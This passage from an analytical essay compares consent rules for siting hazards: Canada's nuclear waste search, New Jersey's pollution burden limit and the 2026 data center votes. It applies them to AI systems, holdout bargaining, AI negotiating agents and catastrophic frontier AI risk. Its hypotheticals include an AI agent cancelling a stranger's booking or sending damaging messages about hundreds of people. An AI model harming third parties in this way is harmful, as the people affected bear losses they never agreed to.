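The department must then refuse a permit for a new facility such as the station if the facility and existing hazards together would cause or contribute to a higher total burden than other communities bear. Its rules list 26 kinds of hazard, such as ozone, heavy traffic and contaminated land. As a simplified example, suppose the neighborhood already does badly on 15 of the 26, while a typical community does badly on 11. The extra truck exhaust from the station could be enough to require a refusal, even though the department might allow the same station somewhere else.

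The department can make an exception for a new facility that serves a compelling public interest in its host community. A sewage plant that kept raw sewage out of local basements might qualify, and the department could approve it with conditions to protect residents' health. The department's rules don't count economic benefits such as jobs, since otherwise nearly every applicant could ask for the exception.

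The duty to refuse applies only to new facilities. When an existing plant applies to expand, or a major air polluter applies to renew its permit, this law lets the department impose conditions. It therefore does little about an old incinerator that may be a large part of why the neighborhood is overburdened.

The state chapter of a scrap recycling association and a labor-employer cooperative connected to an operating engineers' union challenged the department's rules in court. According to the court's summary in New Jersey Courts' *In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, they argued that the rules went beyond the law, misread basic terms, were too vague or broad, and were arbitrary. The appellate court upheld the rules on January 5, 2026.

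Residents can influence the department's decision by speaking at the hearing, but the law doesn't require their consent. It protects them by limiting their burden. If the transfer station would add to a disproportionate burden and no exception applied, the department would have to refuse it even if everyone in the neighborhood wanted it for the jobs. If the neighborhood's total burden would stay below that of other communities, unanimous opposition alone wouldn't oblige the department to refuse.

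The limit has advantages over consent. It protects a resident who works nights and misses the hearing, and a company can't get around it by paying the neighborhood's leaders. But it is paternalistic, because it can stop people from accepting some extra pollution in return for work they badly need.

### The 2026 votes on data centers

Data centers house the computers that train and run AI models. They aren't on New Jersey's list, although one with enough diesel generators could count as a major source of air pollution. In most of the United States, people who object to a data center have to persuade local officials or force a public vote.

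On November 3, 2026, 41 local measures to restrict data centers were on the ballot in ten states, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported that voters' concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control. By November 13, voters had decided 47 measures over the year, 46 of them against development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

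In the first December vote, held on December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center project, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). Most of the limit is for equipment and improvements. The city council had approved the bonds in July through two ordinances, and residents submitted 425 signatures against each to put them to a vote. If both ordinances are added to the earlier total, 46 of 49 measures have gone against development.

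Construction of the data center had already started when Clarksville's residents voted, and they were not voting directly on whether it should exist. A no vote would have removed one source of money but might not have stopped the project. A vote before construction began would have given residents a more meaningful choice.

Two more towns will vote on data centers this month. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will decide whether to impose a 180-day ban on new or expanded data centers of at least 2,500 square feet. On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, will decide whether to ban data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. A company has proposed one there but has not started building, so voters could still prevent it.

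A vote against data centers can mean different things. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracks bans, limits on electricity use, zoning decisions for particular sites, agreements with developers, requirements that voters approve future projects, and advisory questions. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, a large majority voted no, but NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development* notes that the result doesn't bind the village board. One voter warned that residents might replace board members who ignored it.

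### Why 46 of 47 is misleading

Measures are more likely to reach the ballot where many people are already angry, so these results don't show that 98 percent of American towns would reject a data center.

An invented example shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose developers propose data centers in 1,000 towns, and most residents object in 200 of them. Opponents get a measure on the ballot in 46 of those 200 towns and in one of the other 800. If voters follow the majority view in each town, developers lose 46 of 47 votes even though most residents in 80 percent of the towns do not object.

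Nobody knows the real proportions, and selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Local governments put some of the measures on the ballot. Citizens' petitions usually need signatures from only a small share of voters, while winning takes a majority. Clarksville's opponents gathered enough signatures and then lost, but opponents elsewhere won nearly every time, which suggests that hostility in those towns extended well beyond the petitions' organizers.

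The selection effect makes it harder to predict how the next town will vote, but it doesn't make a town's own result less legitimate. If Mandan's voters ban large data centers, they will have made that decision for Mandan, whatever people in other towns think.

A more serious limit is that only the town's residents vote, while the costs can spread much further. If a data center raises electricity prices across a region, people in the next town may pay more without having had a vote. If the town refuses, the developer may build in the next town and draw power from the same grid. The first town would avoid the noise and lose the tax revenue, but its electricity bills might still go up.

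### Who decided, and who accepted the result

Each of the three rules gives the final decision to somebody different:

| Rule | Who decides | What residents' refusal does | Was the outcome accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's search for a host | Communities that the NWMO recognizes as hosts, then federal regulators | A recognized host can reject the site. Other communities can object or sue. | The hosts accepted it. Eagle Lake went to court. |
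| New Jersey's burden limit | The state environmental department | It counts as evidence at the hearing. | Industry and labor groups challenged the rules and lost. |
| Votes on data centers | Voters in one municipality, or its council if the vote is advisory | It ranges from no legal effect to a ban. | It is too early to tell in most towns. |

A lawsuit isn't a reliable sign that a rule is unfair. Eagle Lake sued because it had no veto over a site on land it regards as its own. The groups in New Jersey sued over rules that would make it harder to build or run facilities in places that already had more than their share of pollution. A consent rule should give Eagle Lake's complaint much more weight, because Eagle Lake would bear part of the risk.

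Canada's process also had the advantage of giving people more time to learn than most of the data center votes did. People in Ignace and Wabigoon Lake spent more than a decade learning about the repository before they answered, while referendum voters may have had only a few months of campaigning. But the referendum voters didn't need the developer to recognize them as affected, because anyone registered to vote in the town could take part.

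### Applying these rules to AI

The traffic signal system is one of the few AI systems discussed here that resemble a facility. It stays in one district, and the city can identify most of the people at risk and has months to ask them. The three approaches would still each produce a different result.

If the city followed Canada's example, it would look for a street willing to take the extra traffic, perhaps in return for a new playground. It might find one, but people on a side street that feeds into it could end up in Eagle Lake's position. Under a limit like New Jersey's, a state agency would look at how dangerous each street already was. If the affected street had six accidents a year and a typical street had four, the agency would refuse to allow more traffic there, even if its residents had agreed to it. If the city held a referendum, the 9,900 people in the district who benefit would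 outvote the street's 100 residents.

Some other AI systems are also tied to a place, such as delivery drones over a suburb or a robotaxi service in one city. The Canadian case suggests that the operators of these systems shouldn't decide alone whose agreement they need. An independent body could publish its criteria before anyone knows how the residents will answer, and give written reasons to any group it leaves out. Eagle Lake says it spent seven years asking to be recognized as a host, and that the NWMO never gave a reason for refusing.

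Many AI actions have no site, and the people they affect aren't neighbors. Looking for a volunteer works only when someone else could bear the burden instead. Airlines that overbook a flight pay volunteers to take a later one, but when Ben's agent is about to cancel Maya's seat, she is the only person who can lose it. The agent may also need only seconds to act, whereas the NWMO took 14 years to choose a site.

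Opposition is also much easier to organize against a building than against an AI agent's actions. People in Clarksville could see the construction site, talk to their neighbors and collect signatures. If an AI agent sends damaging messages about 500 people in 30 countries, those people may never learn about one another, and no election includes them all. An operator that sought consent only after opposition had organized would probably never need to seek it.

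A building also changes slowly after the state approves it, but an operator can replace the model behind an AI system overnight. New Jersey's weaker rule for expansions would therefore work poorly for AI. If a city had approved one model for its traffic signals and the vendor replaced it, it would be safer to treat the new model as a new facility, at least until tests showed that it was no more dangerous than the old one.

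A limit on burden is the easiest of the three rules to apply to fast actions, because nobody has to find the affected party or wait for an answer. A regulator could forbid agents to cancel a stranger's travel, for example, or cap the accident rate of a robotaxi fleet. Nobody could learn Maya's wishes from the limit, so an agent that had time to ask her should still do so.

New Jersey's practice of adding up burdens could also help where many AI systems each expose the same person to a tiny risk. A limit on the person's total risk would account for the combined danger even when each system stays within its own limit.

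That total would be hard to measure. New Jersey can consult air monitors, traffic counts and maps of contaminated land. No public agency keeps a similar record of the risks one person faces from all the AI systems nearby. The public documents that Shi and DiFranzo audited often leave a system's effects on third parties unclear. A regulator could start with systems that operate in fixed areas, such as traffic signals and robotaxis, because it can already count their accidents street by street.

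## Refusal, holdout and compensation

If each of the 100 residents of the affected street can veto the traffic signals, the city will probably offer them money to agree. The example has assumed so far that every resident loses 400 dollars a year. Real losses would vary, and so would people's reasons for turning the money down.

### Three reasons to refuse

Suppose the city offers everyone on the street 400 dollars a year, and three residents say no. Ruth's blind son walks to school along the street, and the offer wouldn't cover the 900 dollars a year she would have to pay someone to walk with him. Tom thinks it is wrong to take money for putting children in danger, and he would refuse even a million dollars. Greta would be content with 400 dollars, but she has read how much the district stands to gain and wants 4,000.

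All three give the city the same refusal, but only Greta is holding out. Ruth wants no more than her loss, and Tom doesn't want money at all. If the city raised the offer to 1,000 dollars, Ruth would accept, while Tom and Greta would still refuse. Greta's best tactic is to say, like Tom, that she doesn't want money. A higher offer would also show the neighbors that they could get more by waiting.

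*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes a landowner, Taney, who says his land is worth $12,000 to him, although several neighbors sold identical tracts for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may be sentimentally attached to the land. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on eminent domain, the government's power to buy land from an unwilling owner, argues that such attachments deserve protection. If so, refusing a "reasonable" price doesn't show that someone is holding out, and a rule that punished unreasonable refusals would also punish people with sincere attachments.

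Greta's demand isn't obviously unfair, either. If she gets only her 400 dollars, other people keep the whole benefit of a scheme that endangers her. But she can't know how much she can ask for without risking the deal, and 9,900 other people lose if she asks for too much.

### How a good deal fails

If each loss is again 400 dollars, the district has 455,000 dollars a year left to share after covering the street's losses. If all 100 residents have a veto, the deal fails once their demands beyond their losses average more than 4,550 dollars a year.

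Each resident can demand the whole surplus. If 99 of them settle for 400 dollars each, the last can ask for up to 455,400 dollars without leaving the district worse off than before. If ten residents each ask for 50,000 dollars above their loss, or about a ninth of the surplus, their demands total 500,000 dollars, which exceeds the surplus, so there is no deal.

Large numbers cause trouble even if nobody is greedy. Suppose each person independently agrees with the same probability, whatever their reasons:

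| Chance that each person agrees | All 10 agree | All 100 agree | All 1,000 agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Neighbors talk to one another, so their answers aren't fully independent. If everyone on the street always gave the same answer, the chance of agreement would stay at 99 percent however many people lived there. Real streets fall between this case and full independence, but one person like Tom is enough to stop the project, and a street with more people is more likely to have one.

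### Being overruled and reaching agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many of a group's *N* members a sensible person would require to agree before the group acts. If that number is *n*, C(*n*) is what a member expects to lose from decisions that go against them. D(*n*) is the member's expected cost of reaching agreement, including the value of good deals that never happen. The best rule is the *n* that minimizes C(*n*) + D(*n*).

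As the number of people who must agree (*n*) rises, the harm you can expect from others' decisions (C) falls. It reaches zero at unanimity because nobody can then harm you without your permission. The difficulty of reaching agreement (D) rises slowly at first, because under majority rule the others can respond to one person's outrageous demand by getting somebody else's vote. It rises faster near unanimity, because there is nobody else to turn to and each voter can gain by holding out.

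Some invented costs, in dollars per person, show how the best rule depends on the size of the harm:

| Agreement needed, out of 100 | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if the harm is 10 times as large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51 | 100 | 5 | 105 | 1,005 |
| 80 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 315 |
| 95 | 8 | 60 | 68 | 140 |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The best of these rules requires 80 people to agree at the original level of harm, 95 if the harm is ten times as large, and everyone if it is a hundred times as large. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could do them serious damage. They give the example of towns that require near-consensus among the neighbors before an owner can use land in a way that the zoning rules forbid.

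The opposite extreme is a rule that lets any one member act for everybody. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where anyone can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense. People would order too many repairs, because each gets the benefit and pays only a small share of the cost. The present arrangement for AI agents has a similar weakness, since Ben can have his agent cancel a booking and leave Maya with the loss.

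The argument assumes that people choose the rule before they know whom it will hurt. The district's 10,000 residents could do so before the city picks a street. Once it has picked one, the people on that street have no reason to care about the burden that reaching agreement puts on everyone else. The bargain would also be unfair to a neighborhood that expects to lose every time.

### Losses that only the loser knows

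The *Coase theorem* holds that people will strike every worthwhile deal if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this can fail in large groups. They consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them and one person's value reveals nothing about another's. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the group approves a worthwhile proposal goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that approval is efficient.

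A smaller version of the traffic scheme shows why. Suppose the 100 residents' losses are spread evenly between 0 and 800 dollars, and the signals bring gains of only 60,000 dollars instead of 495,000. The losses will almost certainly total about 40,000 dollars, so the scheme is worth having. But the city can afford to offer each resident at most 600 dollars, and a quarter of them lose more than that. If it offers everyone 600 dollars, the chance that all 100 accept is about 1 in 3 trillion.

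The city would like to pay people according to their losses, but it can't tell how much each person would lose. In a large group, one person's exaggeration seldom decides the outcome, so everyone has a reason to claim a loss near 800 dollars. Paying them all that much would cost 80,000 dollars, which is more than the scheme brings in. A more sophisticated procedure could do better than a flat offer, but the theorem implies that it too would fail as the group keeps growing.

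With the original gains of 495,000 dollars, the city could pay everyone 800 dollars and still have 415,000 left. So private information does the most damage when the gains are modest compared with the largest loss a person could plausibly claim. It also matters whether people's values are independent, as assumed here. Everyone on one street faces much the same traffic, so an engineer who measures the danger learns something about all their losses, which makes it harder for any of them to exaggerate.

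### Ways around a holdout

Holding out is less profitable when approval requires a supermajority rather than unanimity. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock describe a "20 per cent protest rule", under which a fifth of the nearby property owners can block a zoning exception. An owner who turns down compensation may end up with nothing if too few neighbors join the protest. Approval also becomes much more likely. If each of 100 owners independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is about 0.003 percent, while the chance that fewer than 20 object is more than 99 percent.

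However, the rule also lets other residents outvote Ruth and Tom, not just Greta. Farzulla points out that a yes-or-no count can't distinguish enthusiastic agreement from reluctant acceptance. It also doesn't show why people refused. Paying outvoted residents their full losses would help Ruth but not Tom, and a stake-weighted vote could overrule him too.

Deadlines put pressure on holdouts by threatening to end the talks. The threat is hard to believe because the signals would still be worth 455,000 dollars a year more than they cost on the day after the deadline, so the city would have good reason to come back. Each week of delay costs the district about 8,750 dollars, while the street keeps the traffic it already has. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a theoretical study of two-party bargaining, finds that the party that loses more from delay is at a disadvantage, which here means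 the city. The advantage reverses when the affected person is in a hurry, so a deadline would mostly hurt Maya if her flight leaves tonight.

In arbitration, a neutral person sets the terms, as the conciliation boards for German works councils do. In one version, used for baseball salaries, each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one. Greta would have a reason not to ask for 4,000 dollars, because the arbitrator would probably choose the city's figure. But the arbitrator can't see Ruth's or Tom's reasons any better than the city can. Unless the residents agreed beforehand to accept the result, the arbitrator's judgment also replaces their consent.

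When more than one site is suitable, competition between them is more promising. Suppose three streets could each take the extra traffic, and the city asks the residents of each for a sealed price. The bids are 40,000, 55,000 and 70,000 dollars. The city picks the cheapest street and pays its residents the second-lowest price, 55,000. Residents can't raise their payment by exaggerating, and they might lose the contract, so they do best to name their true price.

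The residents of each street must still agree among themselves on a price, so the holdout problem returns on a smaller scale. Poor streets will also tend to bid lowest, because their residents need the money more. Maya has no one to compete with, since hers is the only seat that Ben's agent is about to cancel.

Buchanan and Tullock suggest another way to discourage hard bargaining, which is to shrink the gain at stake. The city could ask for consent to a three-month trial instead of permanent consent. That would leave about $114,000 to divide, and both sides would learn how dangerous the signals are before they bargain again.

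### Paying without asking

Calabresi and Melamed sort legal protections by who sets the price. Under a *property rule*, nobody may take what is yours unless you agree to sell, so you have a veto. Under a *liability rule*, a court or other public body sets the price, and you can't refuse to sell at that price. The law can also make something *inalienable*, meaning you may not sell it.

Calabresi and Melamed explain the case for liability rules with Guidacres, a tract of land with 1,000 owners. A town of 100,000 people wants a park there, and each would pay an average of 100 dollars, or 10 million in total. Each owner values their parcel at 8,000 dollars, or 8 million in total. But if enough owners hold out for more than 10,000 dollars, hoping for a share of the extra 2 million, the town won't get its park. Townspeople can also prevent the sale by pretending not to want the park so that others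 will pay for it. Under a liability rule, the government can avoid both problems by setting a price for the land and taxing the town to pay it. FindLaw describes holdouts as the real justification for eminent domain.

Calabresi and Melamed observe that if everyone had a property right not to suffer accidental injury, drivers would have to negotiate in advance for the right to knock off an arm or a leg. *Legal Entitlements as Auctions* adds that private information often prevents efficient deals even between two people, and that some liability rules might do better than voluntary trade.

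A liability rule works well when a loss is small, measurable and repairable. If an AI agent deletes a colleague's file and an hour's work restores it, the operator can pay for the hour. A liability rule works much less well in three other situations.

Payment can't make up for a death, and other harms are hard to measure. Calabresi and Melamed admit that eminent domain pays what land is worth "objectively", which may be too much or too little for a particular owner. Similarly, the price of an airline ticket doesn't measure the loss to someone who misses a funeral. The error tends to favor whoever causes the harm, since people with unusually large losses get only the standard amount.

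Some harms are larger than the payer's assets. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 50 million dollars of damage, and its operator is worth 5 million. The expected damage is 50,000 dollars, but the operator can lose at most 5 million, so it expects to pay only 5,000. It would therefore save money by skipping a 20,000-dollar repair that removes the danger. Compulsory insurance could give the operator a reason to make the repair, if an insurer were willing to cover such a large loss.

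Calabresi and Melamed would sometimes forbid the sale instead, for instance when a deal would hurt many outsiders or when nobody can put an acceptable price on the harm. New Jersey's limit on pollution is such a rule. Forbidding the sale removes the holdout problem by leaving nothing to sell, but it also prevents trades that everyone involved would welcome.

### When money makes people refuse

Offering people money can make them less willing to agree, contrary to the assumption so far. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found this effect in Switzerland in a 1997 paper, which Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) summarizes. In a survey of 305 residents, 50.8 percent were willing to accept a nuclear waste site in their community, but only 24.6 percent were willing when offered compensation. In another survey, of 206 residents, the figure fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.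 The size of the payment made no difference.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this *crowding out*. Somebody might accept a waste site because the country needs one and it has to go somewhere, and an offer of money turns that sacrifice into a sale. Residents might also take a large payment as a sign that the site is dangerous. On either explanation, the offer in effect turned willing residents into people like Tom. They weren't holding out, because a holdout would have welcomed the money and asked for more.

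The surveys asked people what they would do but didn't pay them. Other evidence points the other way. *Incentives and Siting Process for RW facilities* cites a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin residents suggesting that incentives might increase support for a nuclear waste site and reduce opposition, though the paper calls this evidence limited. It also considers incentives other than money, such as independent monitoring, and says guarantees of health and safety and some local control may have to come first. Ignace's residents knew their township would receive large payments when they voted for Canada's repository.

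So the order in which a city raises these subjects probably matters. It could first ask residents whether they accept the danger at all, and what would reduce it. A crossing guard and the power to suspend the signals might win over people who would be insulted by cash. Tom, for example, could accept a crossing guard without feeling that he had sold anything.

### Letting AI agents bargain

Much of the cost of reaching agreement comes from finding people, talking to them and writing contracts, which AI agents could do cheaply. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets with AI agents, predicts that they will reduce such costs dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a plan for a research program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, says AI is already collapsing them. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that if the cost of making decisions became negligible, a rational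 person should always want to require everyone's consent. Cheap bargaining would therefore remove one of the main objections to giving every affected party a veto.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay that Google DeepMind policy researcher Seb Krier wrote in a personal capacity, describes how AI agents might negotiate compensation on people's behalf. Because your child has asthma, your agent quotes a high price to any diesel truck seeking to use your street. The truck's agent pays or takes another route. If a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices at once. A developer's agent would look for a price at which every homeowner in a neighborhood would agree to a new building.

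Krier recognizes that a homeowner might name an absurd price, and he proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same price if the deal goes through, so he thinks members can't increase their payment by overstating their minimum.

That isn't right if everyone must be willing to accept, because the common price must then be at least as high as the highest entry. Suppose Tom has moved away, Ruth enters 900 dollars, and the other 99 residents, including Greta, enter 400. Everyone gets 900, and the city pays 90,000. If Greta enters 4,000 instead, everyone gets 4,000, and the city pays 400,000, which is still less than the 495,000 the district gains. Greta gets an extra 3,100 dollars by exaggerating. The fear of losing the deal restrains her, as Krier says, but it restrains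 an ordinary holdout in the same way.

The city could fix this by committing to a sealed price, say 1,000 dollars, before anyone enters a number. If every entry is at or below 1,000, everyone gets 1,000. Greta then has no reason to enter a false number. But the deal fails if one resident truly needs 1,100, and the method works only if residents believe the city won't return with a better offer. A club does have one clear advantage over 100 separate negotiations: its members can see when their combined demands would make the deal fail.

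Krier has two further remedies, and both weaken the veto. One is a yearly tax on the price a person claims. At 5 percent, Greta's claim of 4,000 dollars would cost her 200 a year, which might well discourage her. But if Tom said truthfully that he wouldn't accept a million, he would owe 50,000 a year for refusing to let anyone endanger his children. The other remedy would make people who block a project reimburse those who would have gained from it. If the street had to make up the lost 455,000 dollars, each resident would owe 4,550 a year to keep the street as safe as it is now. In Calabresi and Melamed's scheme, this is the rule under which a polluter may pollute unless the neighbors pay to make it stop, so the right would belong to the city and not to the residents.

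In experiments, AI negotiators reach agreement easily, at least in pairs. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over how much a buyer would order and what it would pay. Only the buyer knew the likely demand for the product. The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds where theory predicted 1.25. Under the experiment's assumed delay costs, the extra rounds used up 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain. The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest but also created more value. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

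Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side minded delay, and those settings explained 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. This is the most worrying result about holdouts, because an owner can instruct an agent to be more patient than the owner really is. Greta, who loses nothing while the old signals stay, could have her agent wait for months without it getting tired or embarrassed.

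In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by contrast, tough instructions made no detectable difference. Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week and struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get better prices once the analysis allowed for their higher asking prices. One likely reason is that traders, unlike anyone who needs Greta's consent, could usually turn to somebody else. Buchanan and Tullock explain the lack of haggling in competitive markets the same way.

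The quality of the agent did affect prices. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some employees a weaker model. The median price was 12 dollars, and on average the stronger model got 2.68 dollars more when selling an item and paid 2.45 dollars less when buying one. It sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, while the weaker model sold the same bike for 38. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between agents in simulated consumer deals, along with overspending and unreasonable purchases. If the city used the best model available and the residents used a free one, the residents might accept a low payment for giving up some of their safety and still feel satisfied.

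None of these experiments gave each of a hundred agents a veto over one shared decision, the case Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem covers. Their result depends on people knowing their own losses and gaining by misstating them, and making negotiation easier or faster doesn't remove that incentive. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different problem. In its model, each firm that replaces workers with AI reduces demand for every other firm's products. Negotiation wouldn't stop them even if it were free, because each firm does better by automating no matter what the others do.

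AI agents would help more if they could prove their owners' losses. Ruth would gladly show that an escort costs 900 dollars. If everyone with a large loss offered proof, the city could infer that people who offered none had small losses, and Greta's bluff would fail. This works for losses documented by receipts and medical bills but not for fear or attachment, because an agent learns about those from its owner, and Greta can mislead her agent as easily as she can mislead the city.

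*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested small markets in which five AI agents made proposals to five others, and concluded that such markets need designed rules to prevent failure. The results came closest to what the designers intended under rules that give nobody a reason to misstate their preferences. When a decision needs everyone's agreement, a rule of that kind usually has to either let some worthwhile deals fail or bring in money from outside.

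AI bargaining is therefore most likely to help when few people are involved and the stakes are modest. If canceling the whole booking would save Ben $300, his agent can offer Maya's agent part of the savings, and if Maya has already authorized such a deal, the agents can settle in seconds.

Krier limits what agents should bargain over. He accepts that a market can't price a discovery that would let one person threaten civilization, and he leaves preventing such risks to the state.

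## Risks that fall on everyone

Krier leaves catastrophic risks to the state, but it isn't obvious what would entitle a state to accept them for everyone. The companies that build *frontier* models, the most capable AI systems, have themselves warned of catastrophe. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

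That is a personal guess, and the future could go badly without everybody dying. But a developer who believes the guess is right owes people a justification now.

### Why nobody can ask everyone

If an AI system could kill people anywhere, the affected parties are more than eight billion people, many of them small children. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone would agree would be about 1 in 3,000. The developer can't exempt one person from the danger, so it would have to stop altogether to respect even a single refusal.

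The usual substitutes for consent don't work either. No town can volunteer to take the risk for the others. Liability rules work only if there are survivors to compensate and someone able to pay them. Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

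Proposals for frontier AI therefore turn to *public authorization*, meaning approval that a political body or procedure gives on everyone's behalf.

### What "strong public buy-in" would take

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the Institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. The Statement gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Signatories ranged from the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

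Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complains in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He adds that the Institute did ask. It surveyed 2,000 adults, all in the United States.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the polling firm's results from that survey. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which mentioned that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said nobody should ever develop it, and 34 percent said development should wait for confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent would let companies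 develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

Other polls asked about AI in general and offered different choices:

| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly, 11% unsure |
| AP-NORC, published in October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

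The AP-NORC figures come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten people in that poll also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

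These results are compatible, because someone can want both slower progress on AI in general and no superintelligence at all. But they don't support every claim campaigners make. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure apparently includes everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", even people who were unsure or would leave development to ordinary business.

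Opposition also does not seem to come mainly from people who know little about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current systems can do. Among those who scored high, 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who scored low. But people who work in AI were among the most likely to support unrestricted development.

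The public hasn't bought in, but it is harder to say when it would have, because the Statement sets no threshold and doesn't specify whose public counts. If the 30 percent who said "never" held to their answer, support in the United States could reach at most 70 percent, even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. A three-quarters threshold would then amount to a permanent ban, while a simple majority would allow superintelligence over the objections of about 100 million Americans. A company could also try to win the missing support with the same persuasive chatbots that a city might use on its residents.

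### Whether a majority can accept the risk

The argument that a majority can authorize the risk starts from the fact that everyone must live with the same decision. People who objected face the danger if a developer goes ahead, and people who wanted the benefits go without them if the law stops the developer. Since some people will be overruled either way, it seems fairest to give everyone an equal say and let the majority decide. The majority also shares the danger, unlike the drivers who would outvote the residents of the affected street and then avoid using it.

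Democracies have set limits on other dangerous technologies in roughly this way. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, suggested limiting a person's chance of death from nuclear power to about 1 in 10,000 per year, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept.

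Starr also distinguished risk to individuals from risk to society. Suppose each of eight billion people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year. That could mean 800,000 separate deaths a year, or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everybody dies at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but everybody dying at once would also end every family, language and country, so a limit on individual risk can't be the only test.

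Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They also regard the danger of extinction as speculative and think people invoke it to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. So someone can doubt the danger and still object to the companies deciding how much of it is acceptable.

The objection to majority rule on the affected street also applies here. A majority can't waive a minority's claim not to be killed. If 60 percent of humanity voted to accept the risk, 3.2 billion people would not have accepted it.

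A defender of majority rule can reply that the vote may still justify the risk. Democracies have drafted people who voted against a war, and many of us think that was sometimes permissible. But governments usually defend conscription as necessary to repel a greater danger. Hardly anyone would accept a draft for equally deadly work meant only to make the country richer. So the comparison does little to support a developer who promises growth, unless they can show that holding back is also dangerous.

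Sharing the danger is also a weaker defense than it sounds, because some people stand to gain or lose more than others. An 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept the danger for a chance at a breakthrough when the parents of a healthy child would not.

A better reply to the objection is to set a ceiling on risk that no vote can raise. Suppose a plan has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone over ten years. Each person's risk of dying from it is about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times Starr's limit. With the ceiling set at Starr's limit, a majority could choose among plans below the ceiling but couldn't approve this one.

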